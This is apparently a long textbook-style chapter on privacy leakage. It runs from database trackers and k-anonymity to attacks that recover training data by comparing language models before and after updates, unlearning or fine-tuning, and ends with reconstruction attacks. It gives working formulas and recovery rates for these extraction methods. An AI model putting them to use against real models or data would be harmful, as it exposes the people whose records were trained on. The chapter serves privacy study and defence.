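The sum is 119 + 90 − 104 − 90 = 15, in thousands of dollars, and every answer covers at least five people.

T must have between 2k and n − 2k members, here between 4 and 8. If C has fewer than k members, adding them to either T or not-T gives a group of at least 2k and fewer than n − k, so the database will answer. To find the total for a group that is too large, the user applies the method to the people outside it and subtracts the result from the total for everyone.

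Raising k doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist only if k is at most n/4, but a pair of groups called a double tracker works for k up to n/3. Above n/3, the database would refuse so many queries that it would have little statistical use, and individual trackers would usually still exist.

Denning and colleagues proved that a database with at least 4k records has a general tracker whenever users can divide it into 2k + 1 or more distinguishable classes. If k is 10, 21 different ages among 40 or more people are enough. Schlörer had found that ten or fewer characteristics uniquely identified 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries. Schlörer also calculated that if the values of each attribute are equally common, more than 99 percent of possible query sets are often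 general trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. Real attributes are less evenly spread, and nobody had thoroughly studied the search for trackers in real databases. But a user needs only one, and dividing people by sex will often provide it.

### Why the defences were costly

Trackers use overlapping groups, so a database could defend against them by refusing any query that shares more than a few records with an earlier one. Denning and Schlörer thought this was of no practical interest, because once the database had reported the total salary of all employees, it could no longer report the total for men, or almost anything else.

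Auditing is more selective. The database records its answers and refuses a query only if the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal one person's value. One such program, the "audit expert", writes each answered total as a row of ones and zeros, with a column for each person. In the engineering department, subtracting the row for men from the row for everyone leaves a single 1 in the woman's column, so the program refuses the second query. The work grows with the square of the number of records, which limits the method to fairly small databases. It also misses approximate disclosures, and it would allow a total for two women even though either could subtract her own salary to find the other's. An unimportant early answer can also block a useful later one. Finding the largest safe set of answers is NP-complete, and there is no known efficient method for it.

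Statistical offices that publish fixed tables often use cell suppression instead. If an office leaves the woman's salary blank, readers can still recover it from the department total and the men's total. The office must therefore also suppress a cell that isn't sensitive, such as the men's total, which is called complementary suppression. If the office also publishes totals for each sex across all departments, readers can use those to fill in both blanks, so the office must suppress the men's and women's figures in a second department as well. The four blanks form a rectangle in the table, and with m attributes the pattern has 2<sup>m</sup> cells. Finding patterns that lose little information takes a lot of computation, and the office may have to repeat the search when the data change.

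Noise makes the subtraction less accurate. If the error in each total is about as large as a salary, the difference between two totals reveals little about one person. But if the database draws new noise for each answer, users can repeat a query and average the results. It must therefore give the same answer to the same question, however it is worded, and equivalent questions are hard to recognise when users can freely combine conditions with "or" and "not". Rounding to the nearest multiple of five avoids the averaging problem, but users can sometimes undo it with trackers, and the rounded figures may not add up to the rounded total. Denning and Schlörer still concluded that simple limits combined with modest noise could protect many databases at a reasonable cost. Differential privacy later made it possible to track the privacy loss by adding up the ε values of successive answers.

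### Two models in place of two totals

Anyone with access to two language models can compare the probabilities they give the same text. Suppose the first model was trained on a collection D and the second on D plus some extra records. Both have learned from the shared records, so a text that the second model predicts much better than the first is likely to come from the extra ones. The work on trackers suggests that two models that are each harmless alone can together expose the records that only one of them was trained on.

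Such pairs can arise in ordinary ways, for example when a developer updates a model with new data or removes someone's data from it. They can also arise when a company fine-tunes a public model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of the company's own data.

### Before and after an update

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, made the first systematic study of what successive versions of a language model reveal. They scored a phrase by how much the probability of each of its tokens had risen, given the tokens before it:

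score = Σ [p<sub>new</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>) − p<sub>old</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)]

Each token can add at most 1 to a phrase's score, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. The attack builds phrases one token at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the new data beforehand.

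They first planted invented phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in the training text of the new model only. In most tests the search ranked the planted phrase first. When planted phrases accounted for only one token in a million, those made entirely of rare words still got high scores, but those that included common words often scored close to zero.

A more realistic test compared a model trained on Reddit comments with one trained on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the messages. When the attackers supplied the word "Turkey", the phrase ranked second using the comparison but was not in the top 10,000 results using the new model alone. Three other phrases occurred only two or three times each, and the attackers had to supply at least the first three words before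 the full phrase ranked near the top. These results fit the prediction well, since the new model alone revealed very little.

Mixing a few private messages into a large amount of new public text did almost nothing to hide them when Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained the model from scratch. The score of one planted phrase stayed at about 3.03 even when they added as much public text as the old model had been trained on. When they updated the old model instead of retraining it, a further round of training on other text cut the same phrase's score from 3.27 to 0.26. An attacker who misses the version in between may therefore learn much less.

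Training with differential privacy at ε = 5 also stopped the search from finding a planted phrase. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23 to 12 percent, and the model mostly predicted very common words.

### Before and after a deletion

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a developer honours such a request by releasing a new version of a model, the old and new versions differ by the deleted data. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without that data, so the new version contains nothing learned from it. Even then, other people may still have copies of the old version or have saved its probabilities.

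Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested exact unlearning on two small public models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on a collection of texts, then went back to the public model and repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the collection. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted text, usually the first half, and tried to produce the rest exactly. To choose each token, the attacker started from the old model's probabilities and exaggerated the difference between the two models:

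log q = log p<sub>old</sub> + (w − 1)(log p<sub>old</sub> − log p<sub>new</sub>)

At w = 1 this is the old model alone, and larger values of w give the difference more weight. Suppose that, partway through a patient's notes, the old model gives "stress" a probability of 0.3 and "asthma" 0.1, while the new model gives them 0.3 and 0.001. At w = 2, each word's score is p<sub>old</sub><sup>2</sup>/p<sub>new</sub>, which is 0.3 for "stress" and 10 for "asthma". The attacker therefore chooses "asthma", rather than the "stress" that the old model alone would have suggested. The attack also excludes tokens with extremely low probability under the old model, because tiny probabilities can produce misleading ratios.

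The table gives the share of deleted texts that the attacker completed exactly.

| Deleted texts | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented biographies | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
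| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On a set of synthetic medical notes, the attacker's success rate was 0 percent with the new model alone, 14 percent with the old model alone and 21 percent with both. The new model alone almost never completed a deleted text in any of the tests, so general predictability explains very few of the successes. In most of the tests, the old model alone accounted for more than half of what the attacker recovered with both. The second release made things worse, as predicted, but the old model was already leaking. Deletion still protects people against anyone who has only the new model, but it increases their exposure to anyone who kept the old one.

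Adding unrelated text during retraining barely helped, even at ten times the amount of deleted text. Adding enough random noise to the training steps removed most of the attacker's advantage but left the model hardly better than before fine-tuning.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers often use approximate unlearning instead, adjusting the existing weights until the deleted text becomes less probable under the model. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on this method that doesn't require the attacker to know how the deleted text begins. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In many models, unlearning changes a token's embedding only if that token was in the text it processed. An attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning can therefore subtract one set of embeddings from the other to get a list of candidate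 tokens. The attack then assembles these into sentences, favouring those that were fluent under the old model and became much less probable under the new one.

*TRACE* tested six unlearning methods on two collections, removing eight texts at a time from Llama2-7B. The attack recovered 90 to 96 percent of the removed texts word for word. A similar search using the same word list but ranking sentences only by the old model's probabilities recovered 7.5 to 37.5 percent. The developers had trained the models on the texts five times, which encourages memorisation, and the texts were mostly short.

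Exact retraining was much safer than approximate unlearning. In a test on a smaller model, TinyLlama, the attack recovered 51 percent of the texts after approximate unlearning and 5 percent after retraining. An attacker who could see the probabilities but not the weights recovered 27.5 percent after approximate unlearning. Retraining is probably safer because approximate unlearning changes the old weights specifically to suppress the deleted text, so the changes point to that text, while retraining also produces many other changes. Storing the new weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, hardly affected the attack on Llama2-7B.

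Approximate unlearning may also leave information about the deleted data in the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that a simple linear test can recover this information from the model's internal calculations. Comparing a model before and after unlearning also helps attackers with other kinds of data. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025), an attack on chest X-rays that used both models had a mean squared error of 0.064, compared with 0.208 for a basic attack without the unlearned model.

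### A fine-tuned model and its public base

When a company fine-tunes a public model, an attacker can download the original and needs access only to the fine-tuned version to compare the two. If the company fine-tuned the model on its own emails, the difference between the two models depends mainly on those emails. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues simulated this by training their Reddit model further on the newsgroup messages alone. Their relative score adds up each token's proportional increase in probability. "Little resistance was offered", a phrase that occurred twelve times in the messages, scored 215 after this further training, compared with 22 when they retrained on the Reddit comments and the messages together. Other phrases also generally scored higher after fine-tuning on the messages alone.

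*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base, using essentially the same formula as Wu and colleagues. The attack boosts tokens that fine-tuning made more probable, and it recovered planted material verbatim.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tried to recover the instruction-response pairs that companies use to specialise their models. The attacker knew all or part of one half of a pair, such as a patient's symptoms, and wanted the other half, such as the diagnosis. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with its base model at points where the text could continue in different ways, and chooses the continuation that looks most like fine-tuning data. On average it improved on asking the fine-tuned model directly by 9.96 percent, and on an earlier extraction method by 5.73 percent.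 These modest gains suggest that the fine-tuned model alone already revealed much of what the attack could recover. The attack also works with a different public model as the base, though less well.

An attacker can learn what kind of data a company used without recovering any records. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base and searched a public collection for documents that would have changed the weights in a similar way. A model trained on the documents they found sorted news stories by topic with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for randomly chosen documents and 88 percent for the expert benchmark. The search used none of the true training data, so this is closer to learning the subject of a confidential survey than to reading someone's answers. It could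 still matter to a company that wants to keep its methods secret.

### Removing the most exposed records

A developer could try to avoid this by leaving out the most exposed records before releasing anything. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* on models that classify small images. They used membership inference with reference models to measure how exposed each of 50,000 training images was, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and trained new models on the rest.

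When set to wrongly identify only one non-member in 10,000 as a member, the attack originally identified 1.5 percent of all the training images, but only 0.1 percent of the 45,000 that would remain. Once the others were removed, it identified 0.6 percent of those 45,000. Overall exposure had fallen, but the remaining images were about six times as exposed as before. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, which rules out the smaller training set as the explanation.

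The removed images had been masking others that resembled them. Removing all 5,000 raised the attack's average accuracy on ten of the newly exposed images from 71 to 90 percent. Removing only 25 images chosen for each of the ten raised it to 82 percent. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone could expose another person's record by asking a developer to delete selected records.

Complementary suppression deals with a related problem, because in both cases removing the most sensitive item is not enough. But when an office suppresses one salary and leaves the totals unchanged, the person at risk is the one whose salary it suppressed, whereas in the image experiment the people at risk are those whose records remain. A closer comparison is a department that publishes the combined salary of its two female professors. Outsiders cannot work out either woman's pay from that total, but if one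 of them has her record removed and the department publishes a new table, the women's total is the other's salary.

The office can write down the equations that connect the cells and check whether a suppressed value still has several possible solutions. A developer has no comparable equations for a neural network, and would have to train new models and attack them again after each removal. Carlini and colleagues studied only image classifiers, so it is not yet clear how strong the effect is in language models.

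### Where the comparison with tables weakens

Subtracting one exact total from another gives an exact salary, but training involves chance. It usually starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so two models trained on identical text will differ. An attacker comparing them gets a ranked list of guesses, some of them wrong. The high-scoring phrases that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found included "Arab governments invaded Turkey", which did not occur in the newsgroup messages. This uncertainty offers some protection, but nobody has calibrated it as an agency would calibrate noise. The protection is also weaker when both models start from the same public weights, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

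Attackers will also rarely find two models that differ by exactly one record, but this is less of an obstacle than it would be with totals. If two salary totals differ by 128 people, subtraction gives only the combined pay of those 128. If two language models differ by 128 records, an attacker can look for each record individually, because a model has a separate probability for every text. *TRACE* removed 128 texts from Llama2-7B at once, and its attack still recovered between 71 and 74 percent of them exactly.

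Successive commercial models are harder to compare. Between versions, a developer may change the architecture, most of the training text and the later stages of training, and any of these can change the probability a model assigns to a text for reasons unrelated to a particular person's data. The deletion experiments kept everything else nearly the same and used models with no more than 13 billion weights, so their recovery rates are most relevant to someone who fine-tunes a public model on private records and later releases a version with some of those records removed.

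## Rules that hide a record in a group: k-anonymity and text deduplication

Differencing isolates a record by combining several answers. Microdata carry a more immediate risk, because anyone who knows enough about a person can look for the matching record. k-anonymity is meant to prevent this by requiring the publisher to blur the data until at least k records match anyone an outsider might look for.

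### Six patients in two groups

The blurring applies to quasi-identifiers, which are sets of attributes, such as postcode, birth date and sex, that outsiders may also know and that together may fit only one person. In *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*, Samarati and Sweeney counted such unique combinations in a city's list of 54,805 voters, which had cost twenty dollars. Birth date alone was unique for 12 percent of the voters, birth date with sex for 29 percent, birth date with a five-digit postcode for 69 percent, and birth date with the full postcode for 97 percent. Sweeney also matched Massachusetts voter records to supposedly anonymous medical data on state employees and found the governor's records, as Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues recount in *ℓ-Diversity*.

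Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. The six patients below come from a longer example in *t-Closeness* by Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007). To reach k = 3, the publisher replaces the true postcodes and ages with blurred ones, where x stands for a removed digit.

| Patient | True postcode | True age | Published postcode | Published age | Disease |
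|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47677 | 29 | 476xx | 20–29 | Heart disease |
| 2 | 47602 | 22 | 476xx | 20–29 | Heart disease |
| 3 | 47678 | 27 | 476xx | 20–29 | Heart disease |
| 4 | 47905 | 43 | 4790x | 40 or over | Flu |
| 5 | 47909 | 52 | 4790x | 40 or over | Heart disease |
| 6 | 47906 | 47 | 4790x | 40 or over | Cancer |

The disease is the sensitive attribute, and the publisher leaves it unchanged because researchers need it. Someone who knows a patient's age and postcode can now narrow the search to three rows but no further.

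### When the whole group shares a secret

Suppose Alice knows that her neighbour Bob is in the table, is 27 and lives in ZIP code 47678. He must be one of the first three patients, and all three have heart disease. She has learned his diagnosis without knowing which row is his, much as the outsider in the 1978 report learned the race of a beneficiary in County B.

This is called a homogeneity attack, and chance alone produces groups that are vulnerable to it. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagined 60,000 patients in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses. All five members of a group share a diagnosis with probability 3 × (1/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 81. That would happen in about 148 of the 12,000 groups and expose about 740 people.

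Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" sensitive values, which in the simplest version means at least ℓ different values. The second group in the table passes with ℓ = 3 because its members have flu, heart disease and cancer. To learn which of these a member has, an attacker must already know enough to rule out the other two.

Li and colleagues found two gaps in this rule. In another version of their table, the first three patients have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, and their salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 are the lowest in the table. The group is as diverse as the rule requires, but Alice still learns that Bob has a stomach complaint and a low salary. The rule also doesn't account for how common each value is in the population. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus. Under the rule, a group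 with 49 positive results and one negative is exactly as diverse as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, but being in the first group raises the probability that a person is positive from 1 percent to 98 percent.

Li and colleagues' own rule, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. They measure distance by the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, so moving people from a salary of 3,000 to 4,000 counts for less than moving them from 3,000 to 11,000. A group of low earners or a group full of positive tests would then fail. They deliberately set no limit on what readers learn from the overall distribution, because the purpose of publishing the table is to share that information. This comes close to exempting inferences about the population.

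t-closeness weakens the link between the quasi-identifiers and the disease, which is often what a medical researcher wants to study. It also makes the groups very large. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) tested one set of census records with k = 10. The average group had 45 people under k-anonymity alone. Adding ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5 raised the average to about 450, and adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to almost 1,300.

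### Two tables with one patient in common

Patient 6 is 47 and has cancer, and her group in the published table contains three diagnoses, so the table doesn't reveal which is hers. Suppose she also visited a second hospital, which publishes its own 3-anonymous table, and the group matching her age and postcode there contains cancer, asthma and stroke. Cancer is the only diagnosis in both groups, so an employer who knows about both visits can infer that she has cancer, even though each hospital followed the rule.

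Ganta and colleagues tested this intersection attack on two collections of census records, treating occupation as the secret. From each collection they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the samples separately. At k = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in one collection and about 60 percent in the other. If an attacker accepts a one-in-four chance of being right, the figures rise to more than 60 percent and about 95 percent. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness protected people better than k-anonymity alone but still left many exposed, because two diverse lists of occupations may have only one entry in common.

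A hospital cannot check for this in advance unless it knows what every other hospital will publish. Under differential privacy it doesn't need to know, because the ε values add up.

### What the blurring itself reveals

Publishers want to keep their data useful, so anonymising software is designed to blur no more than the rule requires. Anyone who knows this can learn something from how much it blurs. In the table above, the software published 476xx for the first group. If all three patients had lived in 4767x, it would have published that instead. So if Alice knows that Bob and a friend in the same group both live in 4767x, she can conclude that the third patient does not.

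That leak is small, but Wong, Fu and colleagues give an example in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* that exposes two people's diagnoses. Seven people share a postcode. Anyone can learn from a voter list that two were born in November 1930 and five in December. Two of the seven have HIV, and the publisher's rule is that no more than half of any group may have it. The publisher merges the two months into one group.

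A reader can work out why. The December group cannot have broken the rule, because even if it had both cases, that would be only two of its five people, so the November group must have broken it. One case among the two people born in November would be exactly half, which the rule allows, so both of them must have HIV. If the publisher had released only the total, the reader would have had no reason to suspect those two in particular.

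Wong and colleagues' repair starts from ordinary k-anonymity, which forms groups without using the diagnoses, so the blurring no longer depends on them. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that an attacker can still recover blurred details from the published table alone, even if the publisher treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier. He calls this attack downcoding.

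In one of Cohen's constructions, the data form clusters. Suppose k is 10 and a cluster has ten people. Nine are typical on every attribute, and the tenth is unusual on about half of them. For each attribute, the software can publish a narrow range that covers the typical values or a wide range that covers the whole cluster. All ten people must have the same published description, so the software uses the wide range only where the tenth person falls outside the narrow one. The pattern of wide and narrow ranges therefore shows which attributes that person is unusual on.

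Cohen proved that for data of this kind, with enough attributes, an attacker can almost always recover more precise values for at least three-eighths of the attributes in a fixed share of all records. This refutes the belief that treating every attribute as identifying is enough for k-anonymity to protect people, whatever the data look like. The theorem doesn't show how many real tables are at risk, because its proof assumes software that never blurs data more than it must. As far as Cohen knew, none of the free packages guaranteed this, and he left tests on real software for later.

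### Too many attributes to hide in

Twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million possible combinations, so in a table of 100,000 people most rows could easily be unique. A publisher who wants groups of five must blur nearly every attribute or assume that outsiders know only a few of them.

Harvard and MIT took the second approach when they published data on 476,532 students of their online platform, EdX. They chose k = 5 and protected seventeen overlapping sets of attributes one at a time. Sixteen of the sets each covered a student's sex, birth year, country, enrolment in one course and number of forum posts in it. The seventeenth set was the list of courses the student had enrolled in. The publishers said that outsiders might know any of these attributes, but they did not protect the combination of all of them. Cohen found that 33,925 students, or 7.1 percent, had a unique combination.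 Many students had left out their sex or birth year, which makes a match less certain, but 9,125 were unique even allowing for these gaps.

Cohen then tried to identify students as an employer might. People list the courses they have completed on LinkedIn, and the EdX data also show the ones they gave up. Using a one-month subscription that cost $119.95, he searched for 135 students and found three, each of whom had failed to finish a course. He was 90 to 95 percent confident in the matches. The data were not 5-anonymous even on the list of courses alone, since 245 students had a list that no other student shared. This was probably because the publishers grouped the students by course list first and then deleted some rows to protect the other sets of attributes.

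### A formal test for singling out

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, and its explanatory text names "singling out" as one way of identifying a person. Cohen and Nissim (2019) defined this term mathematically in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. An attacker sees the released data and writes a yes-or-no condition, which isolates someone if exactly one record in the original data meets it.

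Isolation alone can't count as a failure, because guessing often achieves it. In a random group of 365 people, the condition "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person with probability

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)<sup>364</sup> ≈ 0.37

and the attacker has not looked at any release. Cohen and Nissim therefore consider conditions so specific that a guess would almost never isolate anyone, such as "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and plays the piano professionally". A publishing method fails if its output lets an attacker write such conditions and isolate a record with more than a negligible probability.

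k-anonymity fails this test, and the attack is simple. The published description of a group already fits only k records. The attacker adds an unrelated condition that holds for about one person in k. For the first group in the table, this could be "in their twenties, living in 476xx, and born between January and April". The chance that exactly one of the three patients meets it is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)<sup>2</sup>, or 44 percent, and for large groups it falls towards 37 percent. In a table this small the condition also fits many outsiders. With a hundred attributes, the description of a group may fit almost nobody outside it, and the attacker's condition is then specific enough to count.

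This attacker doesn't know which guesses succeeded. Cohen later removed that weakness for data vulnerable to downcoding, where an attacker can isolate many people at once and almost always succeeds.

Cohen and Nissim also proved that differential privacy prevents singling out if ε stays fixed and δ is negligible. Advisers to European regulators had concluded roughly the opposite, that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and differential privacy "may not". A method that prevents singling out is not necessarily safe, since releasing one exact count does not allow singling out but releasing a large enough collection of exact counts does.

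These failures all occur because k-anonymity restricts the form of the published table but not how the table may depend on anyone's record. For example, a program could publish the second group's postcode as 4790x if Bob has heart disease and as 479xx if he doesn't. Both tables are 3-anonymous, but anyone who knows how the program works can infer Bob's diagnosis from the postcode. Differential privacy would rule out this program.

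### How practitioners reply

According to Cohen, defenders of k-anonymity argue that the well-known re-identifications involved badly prepared data, that experts can judge what outsiders know, and that the law requires protection only against methods someone is reasonably likely to use. The EdX case weakens the first two arguments, because Harvard and MIT specialists prepared that data under legal guidance. A defender could still point out that three matches in 135 attempts is a low rate. Cohen answers that the attack was limited mainly by missing demographic data, which had nothing to do with k-anonymity.

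The defence works much better when the publisher also controls who gets the data. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, warned that k-anonymous releases are open to attack unless recipients respect the accompanying policies. Samarati and Sweeney likewise relied on policies, laws and contracts for cases in which the publisher misjudges the quasi-identifiers. A contract can forbid a researcher to compare one hospital's table with another's, which blurring a single table cannot prevent. Ganta and colleagues acknowledged that the designers of these methods did not intend them for independent releases.

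In Sweeney's Datafly program, the data holder enters a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute to indicate how far to distrust the recipient, and the program removes the most detail where the number is high. Sweeney's *Foundations of Privacy Protection from a Computer Science Perspective* gives an example from the Massachusetts data in which a researcher had received full birth dates but needed only the year. Birth date and sex matched three people on average, while birth year and sex would have matched 1,125.

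k-anonymity combined with a contract is thus a sensible way to stop a trusted researcher from recognising a neighbour by accident. It depends on people keeping their word, though, and a publisher can't hold the whole public to a contract. The same is true of model weights that anyone can download, though a company that offers only a query interface keeps more control.

### Cleaning rules for training text

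Developers apply similar rules to text before training. They may remove duplicate passages, strip out names and numbers, or drop strings that occur only a few times. These rules restrict the form of the training text but don't limit how much one record can affect the model's output. The history of k-anonymity suggests that such rules will reduce leakage but won't put an upper limit on it.

Dropping rare strings is the closest equivalent to k-anonymity for text. A developer might keep only strings that occur in at least k documents. But all k documents may be about the same man, as with the address that appears in forty documents, and common phrases can still together describe only one person.

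A row in a table is safer when other rows look like it, but each additional copy of a passage in the training data gives a language model another chance to memorize it. Developers therefore deduplicate the data, trying to keep only one copy of each passage.

Two studies from 2022 found that deduplication greatly reduces how much training text models reproduce. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on standard web collections copied more than 1 percent of their unprompted output word for word from the training text. Models trained on deduplicated versions did so about a tenth as often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that a passage occurring ten times in the training text was generated, on average, about a thousand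 times as often as one occurring once. Removing nine of ten copies should therefore reduce how often a passage is generated by much more than a factor of ten.

Both results are averages, so neither bounds the risk to a particular passage. They also don't settle whether near-duplicates count as copies, such as a press release reprinted with a different headline or a form letter with a new date.

### Near-copies and overlapping fragments

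*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much near-copies matter by planting artificial passages in a model's training text. It then used a membership test to try to distinguish these passages from ones the model had never seen. The score is the probability that the test ranks a random planted passage above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the training text contained | Average score |
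|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten near-copies, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten near-copies, 32 tokens replaced (about a third) | 0.68 |

Ten exact copies raised the score by 0.31 over a single copy. Near-copies with four tokens replaced raised it by 0.28, about 90 percent as much. Near-copies with a third of their tokens replaced still produced almost 30 percent of the increase from exact copies. The model evidently pieced the passage together from the parts that the near-copies shared.

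A common kind of deduplication looks for identical runs of a fixed length, such as 50 tokens. Changing one token in every 25 evades it, because no unchanged run can then reach 50. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports significant memorisation even when replacements were spaced evenly in this way to evade deduplication. A stricter filter would catch these near-copies, but it would also delete more text that merely shares quotations or standard wording, and it would still miss shorter fragments.

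*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as a member of the training data if any run of n tokens from it occurs there. At n = 50, a non-member therefore shares no 50-token run with the training data. Even under this strict definition, models completed some non-members word for word. The researchers removed the texts that a model could complete from its training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete some of them. Near-duplicates and short overlaps with other documents accounted for many of these cases. The researchers also trained models to complete a chosen text using training sets that did not contain it.

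This resembles the intersection attack on the two hospitals. Each fragment is compatible with many possible texts, but together they may leave only one. A developer could truthfully report that a document is not in the training data and still release a model that reproduces it. By the with-and-without test, the document's own record made no difference, as with the forum post that nine other people had quoted, but its author would probably still be concerned.

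### What scrubbing removes and what it misses

Sweeney tested three ways of removing names and numbers from letters between doctors. Searching for the patient's known details and replacing them caught 37 percent of the identifying references. Using cues such as the word "Dear" raised this to 84 percent, but still missed most nicknames, extra telephone numbers and mentions of relatives. Her own program, Scrub, caught 98 to 100 percent. It ran many detectors at once, each for one kind of item, such as a surname or an address.

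Those letters had a regular layout, which web pages often lack. Web collections are also larger, and a tool that finds 99 percent of a billion identifiers still misses ten million.

Even perfect detection of names, dates and places would not make the text anonymous. One of Sweeney's examples describes a girl who was sexually assaulted at two, set fire to her home at three, saw her parents divorce at four and entered foster care at five after stabbing a nursery teacher with scissors. The passage has no name, date or place, so Scrub has nothing to remove. But there is probably only one such child, and someone could learn her name from a local newspaper or a neighbour. The events serve as quasi-identifiers, and a developer cannot list every event that might identify someone.

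Scrubbing prevents one kind of harm almost completely, because a model cannot memorise a telephone number that never reaches its training text. But it protects only against the occurrences that the tool finds. If the tool removes a number from 39 of the 40 documents that contain it, the model may still output that number.

### Why a long prompt acts as a quasi-identifier

People often test for memorised text by giving a model the beginning of a document, called the prefix, and checking whether it produces the rest. The prefix works much like the attributes in Samarati and Sweeney's voter list, where each added attribute matched fewer people. The words "Dear Sir" begin a huge number of letters, so they reveal almost nothing about how any one of them continues. Each further token leaves fewer matching training documents. If every token halved the number, thirty tokens would narrow a billion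 documents to about one. Real text narrows the number less evenly, since a page of legal boilerplate may match thousands of contracts while a single odd phrase matches one email.

When a prefix matches only one training document, it acts like a full set of quasi-identifiers that singles out one record in a table, and the text that follows is the sensitive value. A table lookup would always return that value, but a model returns it only if it has memorised the document, which is much less likely with one copy than with ten. Deduplication therefore lowers the chance that the model has memorised the continuation, but does not make the prefix less distinctive.

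A text version of k-anonymity would require every prefix to have continuations from at least k different people. Almost no passage longer than a sentence or two would meet this requirement. Scrubbing names from the prefix doesn't help, because the remaining words are usually distinctive enough to identify the passage. The attacker needs to know the prefix, which rules out many strangers but not someone who received the first page of a report, or a colleague who remembers how an email began.

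## How much an accurate release must reveal

An outsider with enough published totals can sometimes work out all the underlying records at once by treating each total as an equation and the records as the unknowns. This attack, called reconstruction, limits how many accurate figures anyone can safely publish about the same people. Learning theorists have found related limits for models that make accurate predictions.

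### Three salaries from three totals

Suppose a firm runs three projects, each with a staff of two, and publishes the pay bill for each.

| Project staff | Total pay |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | $90,000 |
| Ben and Cal | $110,000 |
| Ana and Cal | $100,000 |

The totals add up to $300,000. Each person works on two projects, so this counts everyone twice, and the three together earn $150,000. Cal is the only one missing from the first project, so Cal earns $150,000 − $90,000 = $60,000. By the same step, Ana earns $40,000 and Ben earns $50,000.

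An outsider can work out every salary from the firm's three totals, even though each total covers two people and subtracting one from another never isolates anyone. The totals give three independent equations with three unknowns, so only one set of salaries satisfies them. Small errors in the totals would give little protection. If each total could be wrong by up to $1,000, an outsider would still know every salary to within $1,500.

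### How much error is enough

In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be. Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people, for example 1 for those with a disease and 0 for the rest. A user can name any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. The database may distort each answer by at most E.

Their first theorem shows that if a database answers this question for every possible group, with an error of at most E each time, the user can recover all but at most 4E of the bits. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, that means at least 960 correct bits.

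The attack is to go through every possible list of n bits and stop at one whose counts are all within E of the published answers. The search must succeed, because the true list passes the test. The list that the user finds may still be wrong about some people, and the proof limits how many:

1. Let A be the group of people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit on the user's list is 0. The true count for A is its size, |A|, so the published answer for A is at least |A| − E.
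2. The user's list gives a count of 0 for A. Since the list passed the test, the published answer for A is at most E.
3. Both can hold only if |A| − E ≤ E, so A has at most 2E members.
4. The same argument applies to the people whose true bit is 0 but whose bit on the list is 1. There are at most 2E of them too, which makes 4E mistakes in all.

The proof holds for any method of adding errors, as long as they stay within E. But 1,000 people form 2<sup>1000</sup> possible groups, too many for anyone to carry out this attack.

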